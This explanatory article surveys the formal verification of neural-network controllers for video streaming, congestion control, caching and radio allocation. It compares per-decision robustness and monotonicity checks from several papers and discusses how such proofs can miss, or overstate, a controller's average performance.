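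When every input could move by the same fraction of its range, the smallest fraction that changed Pensieve's chosen bitrate was 8.1% with constant throughput and an average buffer. It was 4.2% in a recorded situation where Pensieve gave several bitrates similar scores. An attacker who controlled only the buffer reading would need to move it by 33.5% in the first case and 14.0% in the second. Finding each of these limits took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes.

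Dethise and colleagues also let some inputs take any value, as if a measurement had failed. Wrong throughput readings could change the decision in both situations, but wrong chunk sizes never did. Most of these checks took 7 to 12 seconds, and one was unfinished after an hour. Insensitivity to chunk sizes counts as robustness here, but it isn't obviously good, because a larger chunk takes longer to download and a player might be expected to consider its size.

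Earlier researchers had noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose 1,200 kbps. Dethise and colleagues proved that this bitrate is never the most probable choice when the last four throughput measurements are all 1,200 kbps, whatever the other inputs. Their introduction states the result for every input, which is more than the reported proof covers. Pensieve samples its bitrate from softmax probabilities, so it still picks 1,200 kbps occasionally. Calculating an average requires knowing how often this happens, but the encoding keeps only the order of the scores, so it can't be used to determine that.

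Dethise and colleagues then extended the method to RL-Cache, which decides which files a content delivery network should keep on its servers. RL-Cache's activation function contains an exponential, so they replaced the function with a shifted ReLU. The proofs therefore hold only for the approximate network, although they found its difference from the original generally negligible. They tested only generic properties, to see whether the encoding would work on this network.

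### Several decisions in a row

Because a whole video at low quality matters far more than a single low-quality chunk, *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) checks sequences of decisions, using a tool called whiRL. The tool makes k copies of the network, one per decision, and adds constraints that connect each copy's input to the previous copy. Marabou then treats the copies as one large network.

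These constraints are much weaker than a full model. The congestion controller Aurora, for example, receives its last ten measurements of three quantities. Between decisions, the history shifts by one place and a new measurement enters, which can take any value the requirement allows. The real network's behaviour is among the possibilities, so proofs remain valid, but a counterexample may depend on measurements no real network would produce.

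To check that something good eventually happens, whiRL searches for a loop of states in which it never does. This doesn't work for Pensieve, because its input includes the number of chunks remaining and so its states never repeat. For Pensieve, whiRL instead looks for k consecutive decisions, none of which is good.

| Controller and conditions | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, excellent | Eventually change the rate | No violation up to k = 10 | Seconds |
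| Aurora, excellent | Eventually raise the rate | Violated at k = 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora, high packet loss | Lower the rate at once | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds |
| Aurora, lasting high loss | Eventually lower the rate | No violation reported up to k = 8 | Hours at k = 7 and 8; over 24 hours at k = 9 |
| Pensieve, good | Eventually leave the lowest bitrate | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
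| Pensieve, poor | Eventually choose the lowest bitrate | No violation for k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |

Some of these violations are serious. In excellent network conditions, Aurora can keep lowering its sending rate until it reaches the minimum and then stay there. Pensieve can play every chunk of a 36-second video after the first at the lowest bitrate, although the connection could support a higher one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve's training penalised interruptions so heavily that it learned to be too cautious.

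They also repeated the four DeepRM checks. They contradict themselves about which requirement held, but the proof they describe matches the requirement that held in Verily, which concerns a single large job and an empty cluster.

One entry in the table is wrong. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, checked Aurora again and found that it can go indefinitely without lowering its rate under lasting high loss. They attribute the earlier result to an incorrect encoding, and report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. A sound verifier cannot detect this kind of error, because it can only check the constraints it receives.

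Searching up to a fixed k also can't prove anything about longer runs. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) addresses this with k-induction, which considers sequences of k decisions that begin in any state, including states the system may never reach. If every sequence of five decisions in excellent conditions includes a rate increase, then the sender raises its rate at least once in every five decisions for as long as those conditions last. If a sequence without an increase exists but doesn't begin in a valid starting state, the check is inconclusive and the engineer tries a larger k.

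### Comparing two runs of the same controller

Most of these requirements need an expert to pick a situation and state the right decision. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid this by comparing the controller with itself. If π(x) is the action for input x, their symbolic properties have the form

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every permitted change s

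where X is a range of states, f compares the two actions and d is a tolerance. For robustness, every input can change by up to ε in either direction, and f is the size of the change in the action. For monotonicity, one input moves in one direction and f measures how far the action moves the wrong way. For example, if measured throughput rises and nothing else changes, Pensieve's bitrate shouldn't fall by three levels or more. Nobody has to know which bitrate is right.

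The diffRL tool makes two copies of the network and gives x to one and x + s to the other. These controllers take the action with the highest score, and verifiers have difficulty with a condition on the highest score when any score might be the highest. diffRL therefore creates a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. With six bitrates, there are six ways to fall by at least three levels. (The formal definition forbids only falls of more than three levels, but the queries include falls of exactly three.) One query is whether any permitted x and s make 1,440p the top choice in the first copy and 240p the top choice in the second, which is a set of linear conditions on the scores. The property holds exactly when the answer to every query is no.

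Zangooei and colleagues ran each query for up to 600 seconds on each suitable verifier among Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN. For Pensieve, with ε at 0.01, the verifiers answered most queries when each input could vary over the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more queries timed out when inputs could vary over the full range. Halving the width of the hidden layers reduced the number of unresolved queries by about 45% and left the reward during training nearly unchanged. Violations became less common during training, but a few remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training.

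No verifier was best in every case. For about 60% of the resolved queries on the larger Pensieve network, only one of the two applicable tools finished in time.

The most striking violation came from CMARS, which divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users. In one nearly idle state, changing the inputs, which run from 0 to 1, by at most 0.001 raised an allocation from 3 units to 29, in a model with only 30 levels. Averages from ordinary test runs could easily hide a fault like this.

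Aurora draws its action, a continuous number, from a normal distribution, so diffRL compares the distribution's mean before and after a small change in the input. It reports a violation if the mean moves from at least 0.25, which raises the sending rate, to at most −0.25, which lowers it. With the standard deviation of 0.5, two independent draws then have at least a 48% chance of raising the rate before the change and lowering it after. The paper gives about 40%, but its formula yields 48%. All three verifiers proved all three Aurora properties with each input restricted to 70% of its range. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found a violation of every property and the other two ran out of time.

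The proofs cover 70% of the range of each of the nine inputs in this version of Aurora, which is only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the whole input space. They are still useful if real traffic stays near the middle of every range, but the experiments don't show that it does.

Another limit is that the approach assumes controllers with discrete actions always take the top-scoring one. Zangooei and colleagues leave random choice from softmax probabilities as an open problem. The actions also need a natural order, which bitrates have but a router's exits generally don't. Zangooei and colleagues also point out that a network with a constant output is useless but trivially satisfies monotonicity and robustness.

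### Can a bad controller pass and a good one fail?

A more realistic player than the constant one can also pass. Suppose it chooses 300 kbps if the last chunk took more than four seconds to arrive, and 750 kbps otherwise. It avoids the lowest bitrate in good conditions and chooses it in poor ones. With other inputs fixed, more throughput or a fuller buffer never lowers its choice, and no small change moves it by more than one level. It therefore meets both of Eliyahu and colleagues' requirements for Pensieve and all three of Zangooei and colleagues'. But on a connection that could easily carry 4,300 kbps, it streams everything at 750 kbps, or 17% of the bitrate the viewer could have had.

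Similarly, Aurora met the requirement to eventually change its sending rate in excellent network conditions, but the next check showed that it could do so by slowing down.

An engineer could add a requirement to choose the highest bitrate in excellent conditions, as Kazak and colleagues did. That would catch this player, but a longer list doesn't solve the problem of small errors that add up. Imagine ten diverters in a row, where any wrong turn takes a bag back to the start and every belt takes 5 seconds. If the controller makes the right turn with probability p each time, the average number of moves is

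(p⁻¹⁰ − 1) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.6, the controller favours the correct turn at every decision by some margin, but the average delivery still takes 411 moves, or 34 minutes. The average is 93 seconds at p = 0.9 and 50 seconds for a controller that never errs. A proof that p is at least 0.9 everywhere would therefore bound the average delivery time, but only when combined with the layout and the belt times. These are also needed to judge whether 0.6 is good enough.

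Another player streams a two-hour film at 4,300 kbps, except for one chunk out of 1,800, where it picks 300 kbps despite a full buffer and a fast connection. This violates the requirement in the opening example, and a verifier could produce the exact input as proof. The player's average bitrate is still 4,298 kbps. Even if we also subtract the size of both quality switches from the total, the loss is under 0.2%. Judged by that requirement alone, this player fails and the one that streams at 750 kbps passes.

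In the CartPole balancing task, Yang and colleagues required the controller to push right when the cart was moving right near the left edge and the pole leaned far to the right. A controller from ordinary training violated this requirement but scored 500 in each of 100 test runs, as did a second controller trained to meet the requirement. The violation may lie in states that the first controller rarely or never visits.

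*Canopy* (2024) checks congestion controllers during training. Its "performance certificate" covers a single decision rather than average performance. The certificate establishes that when recent delays have all been long, or all short, the sender changes the amount of data it has in transit in the right direction.

### The case for checking decisions anyway

The faults these checks find are still real. A sender that almost stops sending on an empty link is broken, and so is a radio controller that allocates nearly all its capacity because its inputs changed by a thousandth. Engineers can investigate such a counterexample, override the decision by hand or add the case to the training data. A failed bound on an average is harder to act on, because there may be no single decision at fault.

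The lack of a model can also be an advantage. Marzari and colleagues note that existing verifiers, the most mature tools in the field, can check step-wise properties directly, without modelling the environment. Eliyahu and colleagues note that developers train congestion controllers in emulated networks but expect them to work on the real internet, where conditions can differ greatly. An average that holds in the emulator may not hold on the internet, whereas a proof about every input in a range applies whenever the inputs fall in that range, whatever network produced them.

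A controller can meet the requirements without performing worse. Yang and colleagues verified controllers during training and adjusted the rewards to discourage violations. The final controllers met every requirement on six control tasks and scored at least as well on average as conventionally trained ones, although they usually took longer to train.

Such checks may also help decide when to stop training. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora over seven training episodes. The requirements that the finished network appeared to meet already held after the first episode, including the one later found to be wrongly encoded. Since the others never held, more training of the same kind seemed unlikely to help, and the researchers suggest looking at the rewards instead.
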